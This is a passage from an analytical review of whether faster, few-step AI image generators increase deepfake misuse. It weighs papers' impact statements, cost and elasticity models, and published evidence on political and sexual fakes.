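The team's own results support the point about sharing more strongly than its statement does. For SDXL, the team compares its new student with eight earlier methods, including SDXL-Turbo and DMD2. All of them take four steps, as the student does, so it gives users of those models no extra speed. On one set of captions, the student's FID is 19.17, against 19.32 for DMD2. On another set, an earlier method does slightly better. Someone who wants to make fakes with SDXL would therefore gain almost nothing by switching from an earlier method to the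 new student.

This is a sound argument about the marginal risk of one paper, but not about the risk of acceleration as a whole. The first four-step version of SDXL saved its users a great deal of time, and each new team since then has been able to point to earlier fast models. If faster generation does increase misuse, the whole line of research contributed to it, however little the latest method added. A reviewer judging what a particular paper changes should compare it with the best fast model already available, while a government asking whether fast generators have made misuse worse should compare them with the slow models.

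Authors can also choose the comparison that suits them. The IB-Flow team claims to cut the compute needed for an image by a factor of 25 to 50, because its model takes 2 network passes where the slow teachers take 50 or 100. The rival students in its results also take 2 passes, so IB-Flow saves no passes compared with them. The team does at least use the same baseline, the slow teacher, for both the benefit and its warning about misuse.

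The claim about countermeasures is harder to defend as worded. The reflow team lists watermarks (hidden patterns that mark a picture as AI-made), provenance tracking and detection, all of which can be applied to a picture made in four steps. Someone who runs an open model at home can leave out the watermark, but they could do that with the slow model too. In this limited sense, the countermeasures are as applicable as before.

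The reflow and IB-Flow teams published within about a month of each other in the summer of 2026. One wrote that detection remains "fully applicable" and the other that fast generation makes it more difficult, but neither offered a measurement. The first claim may suggest to readers that countermeasures also work as well as before, which the team did not test. Even a countermeasure that keeps the same success rate could let more fakes through. If few-step generation raised the number of fakes from 1,000 to 50,000, a detector that misses 1% of them would miss 500 instead of 10.

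### No impact to discuss

Bajpai and colleagues answered "N/A" to the NeurIPS checklist question on broader impacts, explaining that their work focuses on speeding up existing methods, "hence it does not have any societal impact". They gave a similar reason for needing no additional safeguards. In the same month, Nguyen and colleagues answered "Yes" to both questions for another method that makes image generation faster.

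There is a reasonable case for treating this method differently. It leaves the image model's weights unchanged. A small network uses features of the prompt, such as how many objects it mentions, to choose the number of steps. A prompt for a photo of a cat might get fewer steps than one for a cat flying to the moon in a UFO. Users could already set the number of steps by hand, so the method doesn't let them make any picture they couldn't make before, and the saving is a factor of 2.5, not 50. It also works with many models, which brings it closer to the generic optimization algorithm for which NeurIPS doesn't require any mention of deepfakes.

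But "no societal impact" is a broader claim than "no new risk of misuse", because it also rules out good effects. Bajpai and colleagues motivate their research with the "substantial inference latency in practical deployments" of current models. If reducing that delay is useful to the people who deploy them, the work has an impact. The method also speeds up image editing and video, which have harmful uses of their own.

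With the word "hence", Bajpai and colleagues assume that a change in speed cannot affect society. Their whole argument depends on this assumption, which the FlashControl and IB-Flow teams dispute. They could have argued more narrowly that a saving of this size, on models people can already run, is unlikely to change what anyone makes. Readers could check that claim, though it might be wrong.

### Wider access includes access for misusers

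Most of these papers present lower cost as a benefit, often because it widens access. The IB-Flow team writes that its method "democratizes access to state-of-the-art AI" and lowers the hardware barrier for creative people and researchers. Liu and colleagues expect a roughly tenfold saving to improve "the accessibility of these models on commodity hardware". The same reasoning appears in the introductions to papers on fast generation. For example, *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the delay and computing burden of diffusion models as "hindering real-time applications".

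If cost and delay keep well-meaning people from using a model, they may also keep others from misusing it. A downloaded model costs the same to run whether its user is an illustrator or a forger. So an author who claims a method widens access needs a reason to think it does not also widen access for people who would misuse it.

A simple model from economics makes the argument more exact. Suppose a method makes each picture k times cheaper. How many more pictures people make depends on the elasticity ε, which measures how strongly they respond to a lower price:

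number of pictures afterward = number before × k^ε

Total computing is the number of pictures multiplied by the computing each one takes, so it changes by a factor of k^(ε − 1). With a tenfold saving, that factor is 10^(ε − 1).

| Elasticity ε | Number of pictures | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Falls to a tenth |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | Falls to about a third |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
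| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

Real users don't follow such a simple rule, and the dispute is over whether elasticity differs between groups. Liu and colleagues claim in the same paragraph that cheaper pictures bring in new users or new uses and that their method doesn't amplify misuse. For both to be true, elasticity must be above zero among ordinary users and close to zero among misusers, but they give no reason for the difference. The IB-Flow and reflow teams avoid the problem by accepting that lower costs may help both groups.

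The difference could be real, because some good uses depend on speed in a way that many harmful ones don't. A design tool that redraws a picture as the user types is useless if each version takes ten seconds, but someone who needs one fake photograph of a politician can wait. A misuser may also spend far more on other things, such as building fake accounts, so that cheaper pictures barely reduce the total. Other kinds of misuse would respond more strongly than ordinary use to faster, cheaper generation. Someone who runs thousands of fake profiles needs thousands of different faces, and live impersonation is impossible without fast generation. Misuse could therefore grow either more or less than ordinary use, and an author who relies on the difference should say which kind of misuse the argument covers.

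The table also applies to the environmental benefits that several papers claim. The IB-Flow paper mentions a smaller carbon footprint, the reflow paper lower energy consumption and the SiD paper sustainability. Each picture does use less energy, but total energy use falls only if elasticity is below 1. A paper can therefore consistently claim both wider access and overall energy savings if elasticity is between 0 and 1. If misusers respond to lower prices with an elasticity of 0.5, however, a tenfold price drop would still lead to about three times as many harmful pictures.

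Some claims about access are exaggerated, which also weakens the corresponding warning about misuse. Distillation does not shrink a model, so people who could not load the teacher cannot load the student either, whatever they want it for. Qwen-Image, one of the IB-Flow team's teachers, has 20 billion parameters, which take up about 40 gigabytes at the common size of two bytes each. Distillation mainly benefits people who already have suitable hardware or rent it.

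### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact. One is whether the cost of computing limits misuse. If computing is 1% of the cost of producing and spreading a fake, free generation cuts that cost by only 1%, and Nguyen and colleagues' warning would be correct but unimportant. The warning matters much more if computing is a large part of the cost, or if slow generation itself prevents some kinds of misuse.

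Cheaper generation may bring in some new misusers while the total number of fakes hardly changes, for instance because a few busy producers already make as many as they can spread. Few-step models became widely available in late 2023, while image quality was improving and simple apps were spreading, so a rise in fakes since then would not by itself refute Liu and colleagues' claim that distillation does not amplify the risk. The evidence would have to separate the effect of speed from the effects of better quality and simpler apps.

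The positions also depend on whether safeguards carry over from slow models to fast ones. The reflow team asserts that they do, and Liu and colleagues recommend established safeguards without testing them on their student models. Researchers can test this more directly than the other two questions by running the same filter, watermark or detector on a teacher model and its student. If distillation undoes a safeguard built into the teacher's weights, the student adds a new risk even if its speed makes no difference.

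## Is computing cost what holds back people who make fake images?

Computing costs too little to hold back most people who want a single deceptive picture. The cost matters more to automated services that make pictures by the thousand. In live deception, such as a faked video call, the main obstacle is delay, which money alone can't remove. These cases differ because computing is only one of the things needed to make a fake.

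### The parts of the cost

The cost of one usable fake is roughly:

cost = (computing + checking) / p + setup / N + distribution + q × penalty

Every attempt requires computing and checking, and p is the fraction of attempts good enough to use. With p = 0.2, the maker needs five attempts on average to get one usable fake, and so must do both five times. Setup covers skill, software and source photographs, and is spread over the N fakes the maker produces. Distribution means getting the picture in front of people, for instance through fake accounts. In the last term, q is the chance that someone catches the maker, and the penalty might be a fine, a lost job or a closed account.

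Suppose computing makes up a share f of the total and becomes k times cheaper while everything else stays the same. The computing part shrinks from f to f/k, so the total falls by:

saving = f × (1 − 1/k)

| Computing's share of the total, f | Saving if computing is 10 times cheaper | Saving if computing is free |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 2% |
| 20% | 18% | 20% |
| 80% | 72% | 80% |

Each further speed-up saves less. If computing makes up 80% of the total cost of making a fake image, the first tenfold cut in computing cost saves 72% of the original total, and a second saves another 7.2%.

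The formula assumes that people keep working the same way, but they might replace some of their own labor with cheap computing. Instead of retouching one picture by hand, someone could generate 50 and let a program pick the best. The saving would then be larger than the formula predicts. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, use this idea in a theoretical model of a market. They assume that AI easily replaces people in making low-quality content but mostly assists them in making high-quality content, so cheaper AI reduces the cost of low-quality content more.

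The key quantity in Zhang and Zhang's model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers swap one input for another when prices change. They assume that it is above 1 for low-quality content but do not estimate it. If it were 2, and AI started at 2% of the total cost, a tenfold fall in the price of AI would cut that cost by 15%, compared with 1.8% if producers kept the same mix of inputs. AI's small share of the cost is therefore weaker evidence that cheaper AI would have a small effect when a maker can automate the rest of the work.

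### How strongly supply responds

The number of extra fakes depends on how strongly makers respond to the lower total cost. If η is the elasticity of supply with respect to that total, then:

number of fakes afterward = number before × (1 − saving)^(−η)

The next table applies this to a tenfold cut in computing cost.

| Elasticity η | Computing is 2% of the total | Computing is 80% of the total |
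|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9% more fakes | 1.9 times as many |
| 1 | 1.8% more | 3.6 times as many |
| 2 | 3.7% more | 12.8 times as many |

If computing makes up 2% of the cost of making a fake image, even an elasticity of 10 would give only about 20% more fakes. Computing's share of the cost therefore matters at least as much as the elasticity. Nobody appears to have measured that elasticity for fake images.

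Several theoretical models assume that supply responds strongly to lower costs. *The Impact of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (2024) treats the supply of AI content as unlimited once the price covers a near-zero cost. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), the amount of AI content rises to its maximum as its cost approaches zero. Zhang and Zhang derive a growing supply of low-quality content from their assumptions about production. These models explain why cheaper generation could increase supply but can't show by how much.

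A price change in January 2026 is a poor test of how people who make fake images respond to cost. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had let people on the social network X generate images for free, up to a daily limit. After an outcry over undressed pictures of women and children, it began requiring a paid subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The separate Grok app stayed free, so users could avoid the charge by switching. The X data in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) begin on February 19, after the change, so they don't allow a comparison with the free period.

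A fee can also deter users by making them identifiable. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, report that Indian fact-checkers saw use of the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs drop when it began charging $1 a month. They attribute the drop to traceability, because paying tied users to accounts that identified them. An elasticity calculated from this drop would therefore reflect users' fear of exposure rather than their sensitivity to price.

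### One deceptive news picture

Someone who wants a fake photograph of a politician accepting a bribe might make 50 attempts with a slow model at 2 cents each, for a total of $1. They then spend two hours choosing, retouching and posting the picture, which at $20 an hour is worth $40, and pay $9 for an established social media account to post it from. With these illustrative figures, computing is 2% of the $50 total, so making it ten times cheaper saves 90 cents.

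The time saved is also small. A slow model takes about five seconds per picture, so 50 attempts take around four minutes, compared with 25 seconds for a four-step model. That difference could matter in the first minutes after a bombing, when people posting false pictures compete to be first, but rarely at other times.

Many deceivers don't need AI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world. They judged that 39 of the 78 involved no deceptive intent. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor. Some deceivers spent less. One slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris to make her speech sound slurred, and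 another cut the word "not" from a video of the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi. People have also passed off old pictures from unrelated events and video game footage as evidence.

Someone who wants to deceive people can use the cheapest method that works, so a faster image generator saves them nothing if a real photograph with a false caption would do. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it and don't demand polished evidence. They see distribution as the bottleneck, and AI does not make that cheaper. They also trace the worry about new tools back to a 1912 bill in the US Congress that would have made it a crime to edit photographs without the subject's consent.

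*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) makes the opposing case that a "cost collapse" brings in people without editing skills, shortens the time between wanting a fake and having one, and lets attackers retry until a picture looks right. This is a good argument about image generators as a whole. A few hundred dollars is a barrier for a teenager or a bored partisan, but slow models had already removed most of it. Few-step generation then made a much smaller difference, lowering the cost of each attempt by a cent or two at hosted prices.

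The estimates by Kapoor and Narayanan have limits too. WIRED's list covers only cases that somebody noticed. A few hundred dollars is a modest price for one video, but making a separate fake for each of 5,000 towns at that price would be expensive. Kapoor and Narayanan also set aside scams and non-consensual sexual images as different problems, so their argument doesn't apply to most of the misuse in the rest of this section.

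Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials and, in India, political consultants and influencers. They found that Indian creators of political content often made their use of AI obvious, with cartoonish pictures or visible watermarks, because they feared defamation charges and damage to their reputations. One marketing founder said he would lose future work if people in his small industry caught him doing "something shady". The team found little evidence that technical costs held anyone back, and presents this as a challenge to explanations that emphasize cost, quality and distribution, including Kapoor and Narayanan's.

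In terms of the cost formula, Daepp and colleagues found that the penalty term was large for people with a reputation to protect. It is close to zero for anonymous troll groups and for foreign governments beyond the reach of local courts. Interviewees may also prefer to describe themselves as worried about the law, and the team did not interview any creators in Taiwan. Still, saving a dollar on computing would not give an influencer who fears prosecution a reason to take the risk.

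### Propaganda and spam in bulk

Large operations spread their setup costs over many fakes and can check each one quickly, so computing could be a larger share of what they spend. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated such costs for short social media posts. He compared a team that writes every post by hand with one that reviews posts from a language model. AI is cheaper when:

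(w / (α × L) + c) / p < w / L

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α is how many times faster reviewing is than writing, c is the computing cost of one attempt and p is again the usable fraction. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges:

| Quantity | Assumed range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wage, w | $1.41–9.53 an hour | Job advertisements and press reports on Russian propaganda firms |
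| Posts written per hour, L | 5–25 | The same sources |
| Speed of reviewing against writing, α | 2–10 times as fast | Studies of programmers using AI |
| Computing per attempt, c | $0.0006–0.024 | Language model prices at the time |

On average, AI became worthwhile once about 25% of its posts were usable. With 75% usable, an operation saved about $3 million over 10 million posts, or roughly two-thirds of its content costs. The 95% range for those savings is wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from the wage and the speed of work, and almost none from the price of computing.

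At the middle of Musser's ranges, reviewing an attempt costs about 6 cents and computing about 1 cent, so computing is 14% of the total. Making computing ten times cheaper would cut the cost of a usable post by 13%, whereas raising the share of attempts that are usable from 75% to 100% would cut it by 25%. Computing matters more in a campaign with no human review, where it is the only cost of an extra post. Musser thinks such a campaign can work when the aim is to distract people and the quality of each post doesn't matter.

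He also estimated the cost of losing access to a model. If the provider detects the misuse, a worker needs between half an hour and two hours to get back in, which costs $6.84 on average. A provider that caught 1% of attempts would add about 7 cents to the cost of each attempt, roughly what computing and review cost together at the midpoints of the ranges. But a propagandist can avoid this by downloading an open model, which nobody monitors.

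Musser suggests the model can also describe images if the cost of checking includes a designer's touch-up work. Making a convincing picture by hand takes much longer than writing a post, so image generators save more labor than language models. Computing can also be a larger share of the cost, because a person may need only a glance to check a picture. The table below uses the middle of Musser's wage range, $5.47 an hour, and Prodia's prices of 2 cents for the slow FLUX.1 model and a quarter of a cent for the four-step version.

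| Work on each attempt | Labor cost | Computing's share with the slow model | Saving from the four-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-second glance | $0.015 | 57% | 50% |
| Two minutes of retouching | $0.18 | 10% | 9% |

An operation that accepts or rejects pictures at a glance would halve its production costs by switching to the fast model. One that retouches every picture would save little, and a small loss of quality could cancel the saving. If 50% of the slow model's pictures were usable but only 45% of the fast model's, each retouched picture would cost 40.5 cents with the slow model and 41.1 cents with the fast one.

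Attempts fail more often for some kinds of picture than for others. For *ImagenWorld* (2026), Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues had people judge 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on tasks in six subject areas. The models did well on photorealistic scenes and worse on screenshots and information graphics. They also had trouble editing existing pictures, and tended to return the picture unchanged or replace it with a new one. With those models, a forger would have needed fewer attempts to fake a crowd at a rally than to fake a bank notice or make a small change to a real photograph. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap.

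These figures exclude the cost of distribution. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content. If each picture were posted from its own account, and each account cost 50 cents to create and maintain, computing's share of the total cost would fall from 57% to less than 4%, even with a 10-second glance. Propagandists also don't always choose the cheapest option. Musser points out that Russian operations made little use of faked images and videos for years after the tools existed, which suggests to him that ease of use matters more to them than better capabilities.

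### Campaigns on modest hardware

A whole campaign needs little computing. *Small models, big threats* (2026), by Prateek Puri of the research organization RAND, estimates what it would take to repeat four historical cases with open AI models of fewer than 30 billion parameters.

| Historical case | What the simulation had to produce |
|---|---|
| Email fraud against the company Ubiquiti, 2015 | 2,500–25,000 texts in 15–30 days |
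| Automated accounts around the Brexit vote | 50,000–100,000 posts in 15–30 days |
| DeepNude, an app that undressed women in photographs, 2019 | 75,000–150,000 images in 50–100 days |
| Phone fraud with cloned voices, 2023 | A spoken reply within 1–2 seconds |

Puri measured the computing needed to generate text, images and speech on a V100, an older data-center chip, then ran simulations that varied the model size, picture size and number of steps. He raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for tasks he had left out. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten V100s, which together cost thousands of dollars secondhand, provided more computing power than even the upper estimates required for all four. Puri concludes that rules based on large amounts of computing, such as export controls on advanced chips, will miss this kind of misuse.

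The DeepNude case matters most for images. Puri simulated it with SDXL at 5 to 50 steps, so the result doesn't depend on few-step generation. The paper's main description gives the campaign about a month instead of 50 to 100 days, but even that pace requires only one picture every 17 seconds to reach 150,000. Yin and colleagues estimate that SDXL needs about 5 seconds per picture on an A100, so one such chip could make them all in about nine days, for roughly $420 at $2 an hour. A tenfold speed-up would cut the cost to about $42.

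Both sides can use this result. People who worry about misuse can point out that one person with ordinary equipment can already produce fakes on the scale of a notorious campaign, and that faster models let the same equipment produce more. People who see little marginal risk can reply that the cost was already only $420, so the next speed-up can save less than that. This second argument is stronger for a campaign of fixed size than for someone who would use the same budget to make ten times as many pictures, though Puri warns that scale doesn't translate clearly into impact.

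The simulation counts only the cost of computing, not the cost of the people who run the campaign, the accounts they post from or the photographs they collect, so it can't show how much of the total cost is computing. It also assumes that models of this size are good enough to deceive people, which Puri acknowledges is not fully proven.

### Services that make sexual fakes

Computing could be a large share of the cost for a website that automatically turns customers' photographs into nude images. The customer supplies the picture and decides what to do with the result, so the operator needs neither designers nor fake accounts. If each image costs the operator 2 cents in computing and half a cent in other expenses, computing is 80% of the total, and making it ten times cheaper reduces the total from 2.5 cents to 0.7. If the operator also spends 10 cents per image on advertising and payment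 fees, computing's share drops to 16%, and the same change reduces the total by only about 14%. Customers make more pictures only if the operator passes the saving on, for instance by offering free trials.

Legal risk seems to restrain makers of sexual fakes less than makers of political ones. Daepp and colleagues argue that they often work in legal gray areas or where nobody enforces the law, and have no public reputation to lose. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied spring 2025, when the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing such images and MrDeepfakes, a large site devoted to them, closed a week later. They used activity in other pornographic categories to estimate how many posts and requests for sexual fakes three other sites would have had without the two events. The actual numbers were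 higher, and the researchers found no evidence that the sites were taking material down. Some of the rise may come from users who moved from MrDeepfakes, so it doesn't show that the total grew. The rise does suggest that a new law has little effect on the expected penalty until someone enforces it.

When people who make sexual fakes need no skill and have little fear of punishment, their remaining costs are small, and computing can be a large part of them. But sexual fakes could already be generated quickly before few-step models. The original DeepNude was a variant of pix2pix, an older kind of network that makes a picture in a single pass. Few-step models give such services more realistic and flexible pictures in a similar number of passes.

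Convenience may matter more than the cost of each image. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that someone once had to take: find a tool, obtain and upload a photograph of the victim, generate the fake, and post it somewhere else. Grok reduced these to one public reply on X, where the victim's photograph is often already available and the result appears in the same thread. A few-step model speeds up only the third step. Cheaper computing can still contribute indirectly by making it easier for a company to offer free image generation to millions of people.

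### Live deception

In a live video call, a fake is useless if it arrives too late. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of FlashControl, the slow teacher made about one frame every two seconds on one chip, and the one-step student made about 23 a second. Someone could match the student's frame rate by running the teacher on 48 chips, for about $96 an hour, but each frame would still appear two seconds late because extra chips don't shorten the time it takes to make a single frame.

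The elasticity formula doesn't work for live deception. If nobody could use a slow model for it, the number of uses before the speed-up was zero, and zero times any factor is still zero. The speed-up makes a new use possible. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) predicted this for text, warning that language models could enable propaganda through real-time, one-on-one chatbots. Of the three cases, live use best supports warnings about speed.

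Even so, live fakes were already possible, because older face-swapping programs need only one network pass per frame. A few-step generator could extend this from swapped faces to whole invented scenes, but making 23 separate pictures a second isn't enough, because the face and background also have to stay consistent from one frame to the next. For voices, Puri's simulation already transcribes a victim's words, composes a reply and speaks it in a cloned voice, all on modest hardware.

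In January 2024, criminals defrauded the engineering company Arup with a fake video call. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), they used AI-generated participants to get $25 million in transfers authorized. The case doesn't prove that the video was generated live, because fraudsters can play prepared clips in such a call. With $25 million to gain, they could easily have paid for 48 chips. An unexpected question from the victim would have been a bigger problem than the cost of computing, and only fast generation would have helped them answer it.

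## Has the supply of fake images grown as generation became cheaper?

By almost every published count, people posted more AI-made fakes in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023. The counts don't show that faster generation caused the increase, because picture quality, free access and editing tools all improved in the same years. The sharpest documented surge, on X in January 2026, followed the launch of an editing feature and a burst of publicity for it.

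The number of fakes matters more for some harms than for others. A false picture of an explosion misleads only people who see it and believe it, so a thousand copies that nobody looks at do little damage. A sexual image of a real person can do harm even if only the victim and a few classmates ever see it, so each additional victim adds harm whatever the size of the audience. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people in which McGlynn and colleagues found that sexual image abuse led to isolation and broken relationships as well as immediate distress. A forged receipt likewise needs to fool only the person who approves the payment.

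### Misleading pictures of public events

Of the available evidence, fact-checkers' records go back furthest. *AMMeBa* (2024), a study by researchers at Google and several fact-checking organizations, had people classify the images behind fact-checked claims over two years. AI-generated images were rare before 2023 and then increased quickly. The share of claims that relied on an image did not rise with them, so AI images seem to have partly replaced other misleading images. It is harder to tell whether the total number of misleading images grew, because fact-checkers investigate about as many claims as their staff can handle. A large increase in fakes would therefore change the mix of their cases more than the number.

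On X, volunteers attach Community Notes to posts they consider misleading, and X shows a note to everyone once people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, used a language model to read the notes on 82,076 such posts and found that 6,024 contained AI-made material. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, looked at pictures separately and included notes that had not earned a helpful rating. Of about 66,000 notes on misleading pictures, 60.2% concerned a real picture in a false context, 23.3% an edited picture and 16.3% an AI-made one. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) reports the AI-made share of all pictures, misleading or not, in posts on X about the 2024 US election.

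| Study | What the percentage is a share of | Period | AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drolsbach and colleagues | Misleading posts of every kind, with a helpful note | January 2023 to January 2025 | 7.3% |
| *Synthetic Politics* | All pictures in election posts | 2024 US election | 12.3% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Notes on misleading pictures, however rated | January 2021 to January 2026 | 16.3% |

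These percentages don't form a trend, because each has a different denominator. More than a quarter of the posts in the 7.3% figure's denominator have no picture or video, which alone makes it lower than a percentage of pictures would be.

Chrysidis and colleagues found 1,524 AI-made pictures in 2023, 3,822 in 2024 and 5,520 in 2025, yearly increases of 151% and 44%. The 2023 figure is low partly because their monthly series for pictures begins in May of that year, when X rolled out notes on media. Their labels also contain some errors, as 91% were right in a hand-checked sample of pictures labeled as AI-made.

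The monthly numbers rose when DALL-E 3 became publicly available in August 2024, when OpenAI added GPT-4o's image generation to the free version of ChatGPT in April 2025, and when Google released Nano Banana Pro. These releases gave many people better pictures, free access or both. Open few-step models had been available since November 2023, but Chrysidis and colleagues do not link any of the surges to them. This is only weak evidence that speed had no effect, because a model downloaded mostly by hobbyists would not necessarily produce a visible jump on X.

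Older methods still produce most misleading pictures. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, which found that misinformation about the 2024 US election used "cheap fakes", made without AI, seven times as often as AI-made content. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes outnumbered AI-made content by more than 20 to 1. In the notes that Chrysidis and colleagues studied, miscaptioned and edited pictures together outnumber AI-made ones by about five to one.

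*Synthetic Politics* found that 10% of the accounts that shared pictures posted 80% of the AI-made ones. If faster generation affects the total, it is probably mainly through these heavy users, who make enough pictures for the time saved on each to add up.

### Does a larger supply mislead more people?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known case that fears about AI-generated misinformation are overblown in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They argued that more misinformation would make little difference because it is already plentiful and a small group of keen readers consumes most of it. They also expected better quality to have little effect, since producers could already edit photographs and found simple methods good enough. Tailoring messages to individuals might not make them much more effective, because there is limited evidence that such targeting persuades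 people and the messages still have to reach them.

The argument about quantity has a simple form. Suppose the public looks at M misleading pictures a day and producers post S of them:

misleading pictures seen = the smaller of S and M

If producers already post ten times as many images as people will look at, doubling the supply doesn't increase the number people see. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise say that extra supply competes "for the same eyeballs". They add that people predicted a wave of AI misinformation after the release of the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and LLaMA in 2023, and that it did not arrive.

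Simon and Altay returned to the question after the 2024 elections, writing in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results. The longer paper behind it, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, adds that alarm can itself draw attention away from other harms, lead to poor policy and reduce trust in democracy.

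Events in 2024 mostly fit this view. Bruce Schneier of Harvard said in *Not the AI election*, by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that AI did not drive two of the main false stories before the US vote, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. The man who made a fake phone message from President Biden that January said it took 20 minutes and $1. Despite the low cost, nobody repeated the stunt on a similar scale. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which fits the earlier finding that fear of punishment restrains political fakes more than cost does.

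The first of three good replies to the case for calm is that demand is not always satisfied. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their analysis may fit best where a race is close and polarized and the parties have similar means of reaching voters, so people already get all the misinformation they want. In the first hour after an explosion or an air strike, by contrast, many people want pictures and few real ones exist, so S is smaller than M and an additional fake can find an audience.

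Another reply is that supply affects which pictures people see, even if it doesn't affect how many. A larger pool gives users more chances to find a picture they want to share. Chrysidis and colleagues tested whether AI-made pictures do unusually well by comparing their share of the most popular posts with their share of all posts:

virality share = P(AI-made, given viral) / P(AI-made)

A post counted as viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for that month. On average, the AI-made share of viral pictures was 1.56 times the AI-made share of all flagged pictures. At that ratio, in a month when 16% of the flagged pictures were AI-made, about 25% of the viral ones would be. Drolsbach and colleagues also estimated that AI-made posts got 16% more reposts and 12% more views than other misleading posts, after adjusting for topic, number of followers and other differences.

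But a post can be widely shared without deceiving people. A language model rated 77% of the AI-made posts in that study as hard to believe, compared with 62% of the others, and the AI-made posts were nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment. People may share a picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket because it is funny. Both studies also cover only posts that somebody flagged, so they miss any fakes that were convincing enough to go unflagged.

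A fake can also do damage without fooling anyone. Daepp and colleagues found harmful uses other than deception and argue that social context determines whether a fake catches on. A researcher named Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes in 2024 seemed effective at stirring up hostility between parties and hardening people's opinions of candidates. A cartoonish picture that humiliates a politician can do this, and supporters may enjoy seeing new ones more than copies of the same one. The limit on demand is therefore weaker for ridicule than for false evidence.

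On the narrow question of whether AI fakes changed election results, the evidence up to 2024 favours the sceptics. Their argument is a reason to doubt that faster generation misleads many more voters, but it doesn't extend to sexual images.

### Sexual images of real people

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that tracks child sexual abuse images, found 6,310 AI-made ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The monthly rate was therefore about 2.8 times as high as in 2025.

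The totals cover still images that IWF's analysts assessed and judged illegal, so they depend on where the analysts look and how many reports they receive, as well as on how many images exist. The discovery of one large collection could raise them sharply. Counts from Report Remove, a service children can use to report sexual images of themselves, depend less on where analysts look. The service had already received 420 reports in 2026 of images that children believed someone had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). More children may also have learned that the service exists, but these reports and IWF's totals rose together, which makes a real increase likely.

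Neither total shows which software made the images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the tools instead. It found 34,439 downloadable variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image models. Most were made to depict a particular person. Users had downloaded the tagged variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. In a closer study of about 2,000 variants that depict real people, 96% targeted women. Many had tags or descriptions that hinted at sexual use, although Civitai bans sexual pictures of real people.

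About 80% of the celebrity variants were LoRAs, small add-ons that teach an existing model a new face or style without retraining the whole model. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Hawkins and colleagues think this easy customization is the main reason for the growth. A LoRA reduces the setup work for each victim, whereas few-step generation reduces the computation for each picture afterward. Someone who wants a single picture of a classmate therefore gains far more from the LoRA.

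New celebrity variants jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released its Flux models, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December. Real people were the subject of 44% of the Flux LoRAs that users uploaded to Civitai that month. Speed may have played a part, because the Flux family included a four-step version from the start. But the family also included a slow version, and Hawkins and colleagues searched for the word "Flux" in model names, which does not separate the two. Flux also gave better pictures than earlier open models and was easy to customize, which could also explain the increase.

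Counts of tools are also a poor measure of how many pictures people make, since one downloaded tool can produce none or thousands. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) counted the output directly, using posts collected over 41 days in early 2026 from an adult request board on the anonymous forum 4chan. They found 15,902 fake sexual images and 8,203 videos. About 56% of the items showed people who were not celebrities.

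Cui and colleagues contrast this with 4.7% in earlier research and see a shift toward ordinary victims. But some of the difference comes from the choice of site, because earlier studies looked at MrDeepfakes, which allowed only celebrity targets, while 4chan's board has no such rule. A change over time is still plausible, because newer tools need only one photograph of the victim and older ones needed many.

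Cui and colleagues also ran the fully synthetic pictures through a commercial detector, which attributed about 42% to the Stable Diffusion family (including SDXL) and 15% to Flux. Both families have slow and few-step versions, and the detector identified only the family. So even with these attributions, nobody can tell how many of the pictures came from a few-step generator.

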